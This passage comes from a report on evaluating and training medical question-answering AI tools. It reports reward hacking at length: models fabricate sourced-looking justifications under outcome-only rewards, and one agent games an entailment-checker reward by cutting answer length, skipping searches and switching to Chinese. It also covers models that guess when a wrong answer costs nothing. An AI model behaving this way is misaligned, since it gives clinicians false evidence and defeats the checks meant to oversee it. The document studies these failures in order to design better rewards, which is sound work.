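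The choice of reference answer also affected scores. One team fell from first place to nineteenth after the organisers revised the labels and began comparing answers with text written by clinicians instead of text from the notes. Its score for citing essential sentences fell only from 58.6% to 52.8%, while its score for similarity to the reference text fell from 48.8% to 15.4%. Testers should check directly whether an answer includes the needed points, because scoring its similarity to one reference answer penalises other good ways of writing it.

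### Scores that adjust for length

Longer answers tend to score higher when graded against a list of points they should include. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. The researchers used this rate to adjust the scores of all ten systems for answer length. On the laboratory reports, OpenEvidence's score fell from 0.447 to 0.424 and the ranking did not change. In the simpler scenarios, a few systems changed places.

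A harsher length adjustment can reverse which model scores higher. In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Heo, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a medical model whose training had made one version's final answers about twice as long as the other's. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations, the version with longer answers scored 56.19 out of 100 and the other scored 50.50. After adjustment for length, the version with longer answers scored 3.82 and the other scored 31.94.

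Both adjustments subtract the same amount for a paragraph of padding as for a paragraph of warnings, so neither shows whether the extra text helped anyone. A buyer should ask for the unadjusted score, the average answer length and the adjustment formula, and compare tools at similar lengths where possible.

*MDIA* (2026) comes closer to suggesting a target length. It describes a system of several cooperating models, tested on the 525 clinician conversations in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark that penalises long answers. Answers under 2,000 characters scored lowest, averaging 0.47. Those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters (very roughly 300 to 450 words) averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 characters averaged 0.71. When the developers capped answers at 3,000 characters, the average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the overall score rose slightly, from 0.617 to 0.627.

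This is weak evidence for a length band. The short and long answers were for different questions, so some of the short ones may have scored badly because their questions were hard. The small gain after the cap may also reflect only a lighter length penalty. Developers will still have to keep measuring length, because training can make answers longer or shorter. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes answers that tended to "cover everything" under one kind of reward. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that average length fell from 683 to 364 tokens (word fragments) under another.

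### A specification for length

A single length limit doesn't suit a tool that receives both one-line dosing questions and requests to review a field. The limits below distinguish between what the doctor sees first and what they can open on request.

| Type of question | First screen | Whole answer | Never cut from the first screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single fact, such as a normal range | 30–80 words | Up to 200 words | The units and the patients it applies to |
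| A dose or treatment for one patient | 60–150 words | 300–450 words | Contraindications, interactions, required tests and missing evidence |
| A diagnosis | 80–180 words | 300–450 words | Dangerous conditions to rule out and the next test |
| A review of the evidence | 100–200 words | 450–800 words | The certainty of the main finding and the strongest contrary result |

Four rules go with the table:

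- Answer first. The opening sentence gives the dose, the treatment or the finding, or tells the doctor that the search found no adequate evidence.
- Warnings override the limit. If the answer and its critical warnings don't fit, the answer runs over. The same applies to spoken answers.
- Detail on request. Mechanisms, trial designs and background go behind a link. Anything that could change the decision stays on the first screen, because many readers will never open the link.
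- Shorten by removing whole claims. The tool drafts and checks the full answer, then deletes background and repetition. Software confirms that every critical warning is still there and repeats the citation checks on any sentence whose wording changed.

Here is a first screen for the kidney question that follows these rules:

"Give 250 mg of drug A twice a day, half the usual dose, because her eGFR is 25 (passage 1). Test her potassium on day three, because one in twelve patients with an eGFR below 30 developed dangerously high potassium (passage 2). She can take drug A with most blood-pressure tablets (passage 2). I found no trial that tested how long to treat with drug A."

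This 68-word answer covers six of the eight needed points, including the potassium test. Its F1 is about 86%, slightly below the 89% of the 20-claim answer that left the test out, but it is safer. The tool can show the drug B trial and the alternative antibiotic on request, but if her potassium is already high, it should show the alternative on the first screen.

The last sentence needs a separate check, because no passage can support a statement that evidence is missing. In one ArchEHR-QA case, a model answered that the notes gave no specific order for taking the prescribed medications, but the notes included instructions for gradually reducing a steroid. Before the tool displays such a statement, software should search again for the missing item and compare the statement with everything retrieved.

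The arithmetic shows why a completeness measure is needed, and the results from Zhao and colleagues and from Wong and colleagues show that answers with few outright errors can omit a great deal. The *MDIA* scores offer weak support for the 300–450 word range. The other word counts, the division into question types and the rule that warnings override the limit are judgements. None of these studies measured how long clinicians took to read the answers or recorded what they prescribed afterwards, so a developer should test the word ranges by giving clinicians the same answer at several lengths and measuring both.

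## What happens when training rewards correct or preferred answers

A developer can require supported claims, sound citations and a safe length, and training can still produce a tool that meets none of these requirements. Reward training usually scores something simpler, such as whether the final answer matches an answer key or whether people prefer it to another answer. Either kind of reward can raise a tool's test scores while making its citations worse or its answers longer.

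### Why a model learns to guess

Suppose training gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability q of being right, its average score for answering is:

q − c × (1 − q)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when q is greater than c ÷ (1 + c).

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answering pays when the chance of being right is above |
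|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

In the invented kidney case, the search found no trial of how long to treat with drug A. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of guessing the duration in the answer key, and a correct answer earns 1 point. If a wrong answer scores 0, guessing averages 0.4 points and admitting that the evidence is missing scores 0, so training makes the guess more likely. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4 points, so training makes the admission more likely.

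The developer can set c to the harm from a wrong answer divided by the harm from a needless refusal, which gives the same threshold as weighing those harms for a single draft answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to explain why models still invent facts after training meant to stop it. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. The paper proposes that each test question state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for a mistake. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Retrieval doesn't remove the problem, because guessing still scores better than saying "I don't know" whenever the search finds nothing useful.

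Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors alike, so it would penalize a tenfold overdose no more than a wrong trial year. A clinical developer could set a higher c for doses and interactions than for background facts.

Later work found that adding a penalty to the reward may not be enough. He, He and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier attempt to train one model to follow different thresholds in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. The model's behaviour hardly changed with the threshold, and they attribute much of the failure to the way group relative policy optimization (GRPO) divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains six right answers and two wrong ones, the right answers get an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty matters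 only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds, which would otherwise have dominated the training. They then gave a small model different accuracy targets in its prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. These figures are averages across eight sets of questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Accuracy still fell nine points short of the 90% target, so a buyer shouldn't accept a "90% confidence" setting without testing it on clinical questions.

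A model can abstain more often for reasons other than caution. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes experiments that trained models with rewards for accurate confidence and counted abstentions as wrong answers. Under some of these rewards, models could earn more reward by making deliberate errors, which they mostly did by abstaining. A tester therefore has to count needless refusals as well as total refusals.

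### How accuracy can rise while citations get worse

A penalty for wrong answers has no effect on a right answer with a bad justification. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026), an August preprint, measured how often medical reward training produces such answers.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and trained it to search clinical guidelines, drug information, a medical knowledge graph and PubMed abstracts. The model writes an evidence summary with numbered citations and then a final answer. In the first stage, it learned to imitate 38,000 worked examples from larger models. They kept only examples with correct answers and an adequate average support score from an entailment checker.

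They then trained copies of this model with GRPO on 12,000 other questions, with eight attempts at each. One copy received a reward only for the correct final answer. Another received a reward that also depended on whether the evidence summary was supported.

| Measure | Imitation only | Outcome-only reward | Reward with evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
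| Fabrication rate | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Match with physicians' list of needed claims (F1) | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |
| Composite quality score, out of 5 | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |
| Factual support score, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| HealthBench safety score, out of 100 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 64.5 |

The outcome-only reward raised accuracy by five points and nearly doubled the fabrication rate. Chen and colleagues call this confident hallucination. They argue that the model learns to answer from memory and then writes a justification that looks sourced, because searching and reading carefully takes more work and earns no more reward.

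One of their examples concerns a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and a previous heart attack. Both reward-trained models correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin, so an outcome-only reward gives both answers full marks. The model trained with that reward ran one search and made three claims, only one of which had a citation. One uncited claim was that empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a named trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% was for deaths from cardiovascular causes. The model trained with the evidence check searched three times, found the trial report and correctly gave 38% as the reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

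*Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) reports the same weakness in the training of another medical model. Exam questions often have guessable answers, so a model can reach the right option through illogical or false reasoning, and the reward could not distinguish such an answer from a well-reasoned one.

GPT-5.5 graded each response on five qualities, and Chen and colleagues averaged the grades. Under the outcome-only reward, the average rose from 3.42 to 3.65 even though factual support and restraint declined, because gains in correctness, relevance and consistency outweighed the losses. A buyer who saw only the average would have missed those declines. Vendors should report the fabrication rate separately, with figures from before and after reward training.

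### Making the reward depend on the evidence

The repaired reward has four terms:

total = accuracy × gate + 0.2 × search relevance + 0.5 × support − 0.1 × search cost

- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
- Support comes from an entailment checker. Each claim in the evidence summary gets the highest score that any of its own citations earns, or zero if it has none. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support term is the average. If even one claim falls short, the term is −0.5.
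- The gate is 1 when the support term is above zero and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer earns no accuracy credit if any claim fails.
- Search relevance is the share of searches that returned something related to the query.
- Search cost is the number of searches divided by eight, up to a maximum of 1. Chen and colleagues call this their conciseness term, but it limits searches and puts no limit on words.

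The two correct answers compared here are modelled on the diabetes example, and their checker scores are invented. The first comes from three relevant searches and contains three claims that score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The second comes from one relevant search and also contains three claims. One scores 0.95, and the other two score 0 because they have no citation.

| Term | Correct and supported | Correct and unsupported |
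|---|---|---|
| Accuracy × gate | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| 0.2 × search relevance | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| 0.5 × support | 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 | 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25 |
| −0.1 × search cost | −0.1 × 3/8 = −0.0375 | −0.1 × 1/8 = −0.0125 |
| Total | 1.6125 | −0.0625 |

Chen and colleagues also trained versions of the model with parts of the reward removed. Scoring the same two answers with each version of the reward helps explain the fabrication rates they measured.

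| Reward | Supported answer | Unsupported answer | Fabrication rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 1.61 | −0.06 | 4.7% |
| No gate | 1.61 | 0.94 | 12.8% |
| No gate and no support term | 1.16 | 1.19 | 28.5% |
| Correct answer alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 31.8% |

Without the gate and the support term, the unsupported answer scores slightly higher because it used fewer searches. Restoring only the support term helps a good deal, but a correct answer with made-up evidence still scores 0.94, while a wrong answer with three well-supported claims scores only 0.61. Restoring the gate as well reverses that order. Without the gate, the model would learn to prefer the made-up evidence, because GRPO compares attempts at the same question.

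The other parts of the design mattered less. Removing the search-relevance term raised the fabrication rate to 6.5% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Removing the search penalty raised the fabrication rate to 5.8%.

The reward still encourages guessing. A model that cites sound evidence earns 0.61 whether it declines to choose an answer or chooses the wrong one. Choosing can only raise the score, so c is effectively zero. The prompt includes an instruction to report insufficient evidence, but the model earns no extra reward for following it. A developer who copies the design should add a penalty for wrong final answers.

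The gate also checks only the evidence summary. In the diabetes example, the outcome-only model repeated the false 38% figure in its final answer, which the gate would not have checked. A clinical tool has to check the text that the doctor sees.

### Whether the gate favours short, safe answers

One weak claim cancels the accuracy credit, so each extra claim adds risk. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of scoring above 0.7. The chance that every claim passes is 86% for a three-claim answer and 66% for an eight-claim answer. A correct answer with an average support score of 0.9 gets 1.70 more points if every claim passes than if any fails, so writing eight claims instead of three lowers the expected score by about 0.33 points. Nothing offsets this loss, because the support term is an average and no term rewards completeness.

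This model doesn't seem to have exploited that. Its F1 of 82.6 against the physicians' lists means it covered at least 70% of the claims on them. It scored 68.8 for comprehensiveness on health conversations, about the same as the outcome-only model's 68.4. It also named slightly more medical entities per sentence (2.3 compared with 2.1), so it wasn't filling its summaries with vague statements.

Chen and colleagues report that when they doubled the weight on support from 0.5 to 1.0, the model began to hedge and accuracy fell to 74.1%. The physicians' lists covered only the evidence behind exam answers, not every warning a prescriber needs. Like the support rate, this reward does not penalise a missing potassium warning, so the developer needs a separate reward term, or at least a separate test, for omitted warnings.

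### Safety scores and dependence on evidence

The safety result comes from 1,000 HealthBench patient conversations graded by GPT-5.5. Compared with imitation alone, the outcome-only reward raised the accuracy score by 9.5 points and the safety score by 0.8 points, and the safety difference could easily be chance. The model trained with the evidence check in its reward scored 13.2 points higher on safety than the model trained with the outcome-only reward (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.9). No term in the reward measured safety directly, so this gain is an encouraging side effect. But the conversations were with patients rather than clinicians, and Chen and colleagues used their own grading rules instead of the benchmark's official ones.

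They also tested whether the models used their search results, by replacing them with results for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell by about 17 points for the model trained with the evidence check, 8 for the imitation model and 5 for the outcome-only model. The outcome-only model could apparently answer most questions without reading anything relevant.

The sizes of those drops in accuracy are uncertain because each may compare results from two different sets of questions. The researchers describe a test on 800 questions, but the starting accuracies are identical to the averages for the full question sets. Comparing the two models with each other avoids this problem. When given irrelevant evidence, the outcome-only model answered 69.4% of questions correctly, and the model trained with the evidence check answered 58.5% correctly.

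That is good evidence that the second model relied on its sources. It also means that a poor search harms such a model's answers more, unless the model abstains. The test counted only correct answers, so it can't show whether the model correctly declined to answer when the evidence was irrelevant or relied on that evidence and answered wrongly.

A few features of the study make its fabrication rates more credible. The judge, GPT-5.5, was separate from the checker that supplied the reward. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave nearly the same rates, and physicians who reviewed 300 cited claims agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. The pattern also held in a larger model with 14 billion parameters, which had fabrication rates of 15.2% after imitation, 30.5% after outcome-only training and 4.3% after training with the evidence check.

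Both models are far smaller than those in leading commercial products. The questions came from licensing exams and similar tests, where a model can often remember the answer, so unsupported shortcuts can earn reward. Questions about new drugs may offer fewer shortcuts. The same team designed both the reward and the benchmark, and nobody has reported an independent replication. The study is a strong reason to measure fabrication after reward training, but it can't predict the rate in a particular product.

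### Whether reward-trained agents cite what they used

In a September preprint, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested whether rewarding correct answers changes citation faithfulness. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model Chen and colleagues also used, with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other groups had trained from it. The training rewarded all three agents for correct answers, and also rewarded R-Search for steps in its search.

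Khan and Bhuyan used the planting probe, in which they copied words from a model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited and checked whether the citation moved there. In one case, the base model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. When they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

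A moved citation shows an effect of the planted words only if the model would not have cited that passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, in which they ran the same question with the same passages but without the planted words:

attributable rate = citation rate with planted words − citation rate without them

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model repeats its original answer. When the researchers swapped in a passage from an unrelated question without planted words, the models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

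The control made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The base model cited 79% to 90% of these passages somewhere in its new answer with the planted words, and all of them without the planted words. The researchers had selected passages that were already in the answer, so the high raw percentages reflected that selection.

The main comparison used passages that the search had returned and the model had not cited. These are the attributable rates:

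| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ reliably from the base model on any of the four sets. R-Search was slightly worse on all four, but only the three-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant, and two further checks did not confirm it. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Seven points would be half the base model's rate on Natural Questions.

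The comparison has other limitations. The agents had learned to run their own searches, but here they received five fixed passages and had to answer in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, so the two models' rates come from partly different questions. The guessing argument would predict that Search-R1 would decline less often than the base model, although the unfamiliar format may explain why it declined more. Khan and Bhuyan also note that a model that cites the altered passage may just be following its instructions, since the passage now contains the words of the claim.

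The two studies appear to disagree. One found that outcome-only training nearly doubled a citation problem, and the other found almost no change. Both tested Search-R1. Chen and colleagues measured a fabrication rate of 25.2% for it, compared with 17.7% for the base model with ordinary retrieval, whereas Khan and Bhuyan found no reliable difference between the two.

The results are compatible because the studies measured different properties. A model can support its claims less often while still moving its citations towards planted words at the same rate as before. Khan and Bhuyan also discarded any answer with a sentence that lacked a citation. The outcome-only answer in the diabetes example had two such sentences, so their method would have excluded it, while Chen and colleagues counted both sentences as fabrications. One study used medical exam questions and the other used general knowledge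 questions. The studies also differed in how much control the agent had over the evidence. An agent that runs its own searches can search too little and fill the gap from memory, unlike one that receives five fixed passages.

Neither study found that a reward for correct answers improved citations. A developer who uses such a reward should measure support and faithfulness separately, both before and after training.

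### When preferred answers get longer

Many useful medical answers can't be checked against a single correct option, so developers often train on preferences instead. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they would choose, and its prediction becomes the score. Another approach is a rubric reward, in which a grader awards points for each listed item that the answer covers.

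Preference comparisons and rubric scoring can both favour longer answers. A person comparing two answers may take detail as a sign of quality, and a longer answer has more chances to cover a rubric item. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewarding length and confidence over accuracy pushes a model towards detailed fabrications. The argument is theoretical, and there is little medical evidence for it.

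*QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical model that Alibaba trained partly on people's preferences. The developers name inflated length as one way a model can game its helpfulness score. To counter such gaming, they had people label new answers from the model as training continued, and updated the reward model with those labels. The report shows that they considered length a risk, but it gives no answer lengths from before or after the remedy, so the size of the effect and whether the remedy worked are unknown.

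The same report compares GRPO with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. The model trained on pairs scored higher for comprehensiveness (2.72 out of 3, compared with 2.56 for GRPO) but lower for honesty (2.16, compared with 2.40). Li and colleagues use "honesty" to mean medical accuracy. More complete answers can therefore be less accurate, but without the answer lengths it is unclear whether extra text caused the errors.

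The Gazal-R1 developers, Adly and colleagues, also blame a preference for long answers, with less justification. After reward training, their model improved on three medical tests but fell from 72.3% to 71.9% on MedMCQA, which consists mostly of short factual questions. They attribute the fall to training that favours the detailed explanations people like, but they didn't test this, and a fall of 0.4 points may be chance. The explanation also doesn't fit their reward, which had no term for human preferences and was higher for short correct answers than for long ones.

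In an early run, the developers penalised overlong outputs, and the average length fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465. Some of the shorter outputs were badly written and contained what looked like hallucinations. The developers concluded that the penalty was too blunt. The token counts probably include the model's reasoning, so they don't show how long the displayed answers were.

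The developers then tried a reward that fell with length when the answer was correct and rose with length when it was wrong, to encourage more thought on hard questions. Outputs gradually grew longer, and the model began repeating phrases to increase its reward, so they added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences. The side effects would be worse in a clinical tool, because a model that predicts its answer is wrong would earn more reward by writing at length, and the least reliable answers could become the longest to check.

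In 2026 measurements, training lengthened the answers of one version of KMed-31B, while the reward in *Health-SCORE* shortened answers. Longer answers are therefore a common risk of these rewards but not inevitable, and whether they occur depends on what the grader counts.

Suppose a rubric for the kidney question gives one point for each of the eight needed items and deducts nothing for other content. A sentence with a 30% chance of covering an item earns 0.3 points on average, and leaving it out earns none. The model therefore maximizes its expected score by adding every sentence that might earn a point, including ones with no source. If the rubric deducted c points for an unsupported sentence, adding a doubtful one would raise the expected score only when its chance of earning the point was above c ÷ (1 + c).

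Such a deduction would discourage invented detail but not padding, since a true, well-cited but irrelevant sentence would not lower the reward. The developer therefore also has to track the length of the displayed answer throughout training. If answers get longer without covering more of the needed items, the model is adding text that a doctor must read for no benefit.

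## What happens when the citation checker becomes the reward

A straightforward way to reduce unsupported claims is to reward the model for each claim that an entailment checker accepts. MedAgent-R1's gated reward works roughly this way, and it reduced fabrication. But a model can also raise its acceptance rate by making fewer claims, or by writing in a way that the checker handles badly.

*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) used four checkers as rewards for training the same medical agent. The study came from the team that had earlier built MedRAGChecker to evaluate answers. One of the four checkers had almost no influence on the training, and another led the model to take a series of shortcuts.

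### The agent, the checkers and the reward

The agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with GRPO. MedAgent-R1 also started from this small open model. The agent can search about 26 million passages from PubMed abstracts, a clinical reference work, textbooks and Wikipedia, and each search returns five passages. It can also send a draft to the checker and read the verdicts before it answers.

Training used 1,513 questions from PubMedQA and two sets of consumer health questions. The main test had 1,479 questions: 87 held back from the training sources, 674 about medicines, 618 yes-or-no questions on biomedical research, and 100 consumer health questions. The reported results average the scores from these four sets with equal weight, so each of the 87 held-back questions counts nearly eight times as much as a question about medicines.

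The reward for an answer is:

reward = base score × (1 + checker score) + format penalty

- The base score runs from 0 to 1. Exact agreement with a reference answer makes up 58% of it, words shared with the reference 25%, and length 17%. The length part reaches its maximum at 80 characters.
- The checker score is an average over the answer's claims. A backed claim adds the checker's confidence, a claim that is not addressed adds zero, and a contradicted claim subtracts 1.5 times the confidence. The paper limits the result to between −1 and +1.
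- The format penalty is −0.5 if the answer lacks the tags that should enclose it, −0.3 if it is shorter than 50 characters, and otherwise zero.

Ji and colleagues multiply the two scores so that good support can't make up for a wrong answer, but in practice this gives little protection. An answer of several sentences almost never matches the reference exactly, and the trained models scored only about 0.2 for shared words. The base score of such an answer is about 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.17, or 0.22. The 0.17, more than three quarters of the total, comes from being at least 80 characters long. A completely wrong answer of that length still gets the 0.17, which the checker can nearly double.

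| Checker | Who splits the answer into claims | Who labels the claims | Support rate | BERTScore after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Software, by sentence | Meditron, a medical language model | 0% | 0.599 |
| Classifier | Software, by sentence | PubMedBERT, a small model trained on labelled pairs from hospital notes | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini | Meditron | 75.8% | 0.565 |
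| GPT | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 86.1% | 0.591 |

BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference text, here one written by a physician. The model scored 0.538 before training.

### A checker that labels everything the same

The log-probability checker calculates how likely Meditron is to produce each of the three labels, given a claim and a passage, and picks the most likely one. It labelled 97% to 99% of claims as not addressed, regardless of the evidence. Those claims add zero, so the checker score was close to zero for nearly every answer and the multiplier stayed at 1. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same question, and the checker no longer produced any. Ji and colleagues call this signal collapse.

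Training would look normal, because the base score and the format penalty would still give some attempts higher rewards than others. An accuracy test would not have revealed the problem either. A version of Meditron trained for entailment gets 81.2% of labels right, close to the classifier's 84.1% on its own test, but neither figure measures how a checker will label the claims that this particular agent writes.

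The researchers then repaired the checker one step at a time. At first it received only 256 tokens of the retrieved text, about one or two sentences per passage. Raising the limit to 768 tokens lifted the support rate from 0% to 35.7%. The rate rose to 37.5% when GPT-4o-mini split the answer into single claims, and to between 65.6% and 77.5% when GPT-4o-mini also labeled those claims.

Ji and colleagues conclude that signal collapse is specific to log-probability scoring, because the classifier gave varied labels across the same pairs of claims and passages. Their repairs suggest that the missing text contributed at least as much as the scoring method. A developer whose checker rarely finds support should first examine the checker's input.

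The model trained with the collapsed checker still improved, and GPT-4o-mini judged 80.1% of its claims to be supported. The researchers attributed the improvement to the compulsory checking step, which taught the model to format its answers correctly. Of its answers, 98.9% had the required tags, compared with 58.6% for a model that only searched. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a product as "trained with an evidence checker" even if the checker's verdicts contributed nothing. The share of claims that received each label during training would reveal this.

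### A checker that is easy to satisfy

Ji and colleagues call the GPT checker "strong", meaning that it accepts a large share of claims, not that it is more accurate. Its instructions penalise the "not addressed" label, which pushes it towards a definite verdict. When the researchers used this checker as the reward, the model learned a new shortcut each time they closed the previous one.

| Change to the training | What followed |
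|---|---|
| GPT checker with no safeguards | Average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters |
| Added the format penalty | Length recovered to 216 characters, but 98% of answers involved no search |
| Added a bonus of 0.1 for searching | The search rate rose to 96.6%, but length fell back to 141 characters |
| Limited searches, checks and turns according to the question's difficulty | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese |
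| Told the model to answer in English, and retrained it | The Chinese answers disappeared |

One test question was whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, a rare and fatal brain disorder. The model trained with the unguarded GPT checker answered in one sentence that eating them may not cause it, but that the person should avoid doing so. The checker identified one claim and marked it as supported, so the answer got a perfect support score even though it gave the reader no reasons or evidence.

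The reward formula makes this attractive. Suppose two answers have the same base score of 0.3, and the checker is 90% confident in every label. A short answer makes one claim, which the checker accepts:

0.3 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.57

A longer answer makes five claims. The checker accepts three and labels two as not addressed, so the checker score is 3 × 0.9 ÷ 5, or 0.54:

0.3 × (1 + 0.54) = 0.46

The longer answer has three times as many supported claims but earns less. If one of its two doubtful claims contradicted a passage, its reward would drop further, to 0.38. It would need a base score of 0.37 instead of 0.30 to match the shorter answer's reward of 0.57. Without an exact match, its shared-word score would have to rise by 0.28, which is more than any of these models scored on average. A five-claim answer can also earn 0.57 if all five claims pass, but the model can get the same reward much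 more easily by stopping after its safest claim.

The format penalty can't prevent this. It stops applying at 50 characters, and the length part of the base score stops growing at 80, so an 80-character answer avoids the penalty and gets the full length score. In the invented kidney case, "Give 250 mg of drug A twice a day, because her kidney function is severely reduced" is just long enough, but it leaves out the potassium test.

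Search avoidance has a similar explanation, since a search may return a passage that contradicts the draft. The bonus rewarded searching but not using the results. The checker's prompt was in English, and Ji and colleagues think that switching to Chinese lowered the risk of a "contradicted" label. The length part of the base score is the same in any language.

It is less clear that each countermeasure caused the next shortcut, because all three problems also developed in a single run without safeguards. The paper's plot of that run shows the checker's reward levelling off at about step 50 of training, length collapsing at about step 60, searches dropping at about step 110 and non-English text appearing at about step 140. A developer who watched only the reward would have considered the run a success at step 50.

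### Whether a moderate checker trains a better model

Ji and colleagues argue that a moderate signal trains a better model than a strong one, based on the classifier, which accepted 54.0% of claims and did not lead to the shortcuts. The evidence for this broader claim is much weaker than the evidence for the shortcuts.

The BERTScores differ by 0.009 (0.600 against 0.591), with one training run per checker. The researchers accept that a gap this small may be noise, but still treat the ordering as robust. Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the noise. They kept the checking step but gave the checker's score zero weight, which should produce nearly the same reward as the collapsed checker. That model scored 0.576, against 0.599 with the collapsed checker. This gap of 0.023 is more than twice the one behind the researchers' conclusion, although the runs also differed in other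 ways, including the verdicts the agent could read.

Changing the weight on the checker score reverses the order:

| Weight on the checker score | BERTScore with the classifier | BERTScore with the GPT checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.547 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.584 |

The classifier does better only at the weight used for the main results. With all the safeguards in place, the GPT checker also reached 0.601.

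Results on the other base models were mixed. On Llama-3.1-8B the classifier again beat the GPT checker, by 0.521 to 0.437, because only half of the answers from the model trained with the GPT checker kept the required format. But the log-probability checker did best on Llama, at 0.597, and on Qwen3-4B, at 0.594. On Qwen2.5-7B it came within 0.001 of the classifier. So a checker that contributed almost nothing to the reward did about as well as any other. BERTScore may be a poor way to detect better evidence, since an answer can resemble the physician's text without containing a single supported claim.

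The support rates are even harder to interpret. According to the paper's limitations section, GPT-4o-mini scored them all, and it was also one of the training checkers. If so, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its checker got its 86.1% from that same checker, and the model with the collapsed checker (80.1%) gave better-supported answers than the model with the moderate one (54.0%). But elsewhere the paper treats the 54.0% as the classifier's own score, which would mean that different checkers produced the two rates and they can't be compared.

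Other figures conflict too. One table gives the classifier's model a support rate of 80.1% instead of 54.0%, though the numbers beside it match the collapsed checker's row and may be a copying error. The fully guarded GPT model has a support rate of 100% in the text and 88.2% in a table. That table also shows that it ran 0.31 searches per question, so at least 69% of questions had no search. The researchers present this as a saving, but in a tool meant to cite what it finds, it looks like the search avoidance they set out to fix.

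Some results favour the classifier. On MIRAGE, a collection of medical exam and research questions, its model answered 58.3% correctly and ran 1.2 searches per question, compared with 52.1% and 0.2 for the GPT checker's model. Neither had trained on multiple-choice questions, and again there was one run of each. A high acceptance rate also doesn't always lead to shortcuts. On Qwen3-4B, the classifier's support rate was 85.3%, and answers kept their format and quality. Ji and colleagues suggest that smaller models can reach fewer shortcuts but haven't tested this.

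The evidence for the shortcuts is convincing because the changes were so large. A two-thirds drop in answer length, or 98% of answers written without a search, is unlikely to be chance. The developer's task is to repair the reward. It would be a mistake to choose a checker that accepts fewer claims on the basis of a 0.009-point difference in BERTScore.

### Rewards that also pay for coverage

The formula is weak because it averages over only the claims that the model includes in its answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in work at Meta on general knowledge questions. Rewarding only the share of claims that were factual made answers shorter and less detailed. When the reward also took detail into account, some answers drifted off the subject. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment identified him as an immigration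 lawyer, wrote that it had few details, and filled the rest of the answer with correct facts about immigration law.

Their final reward has three parts:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

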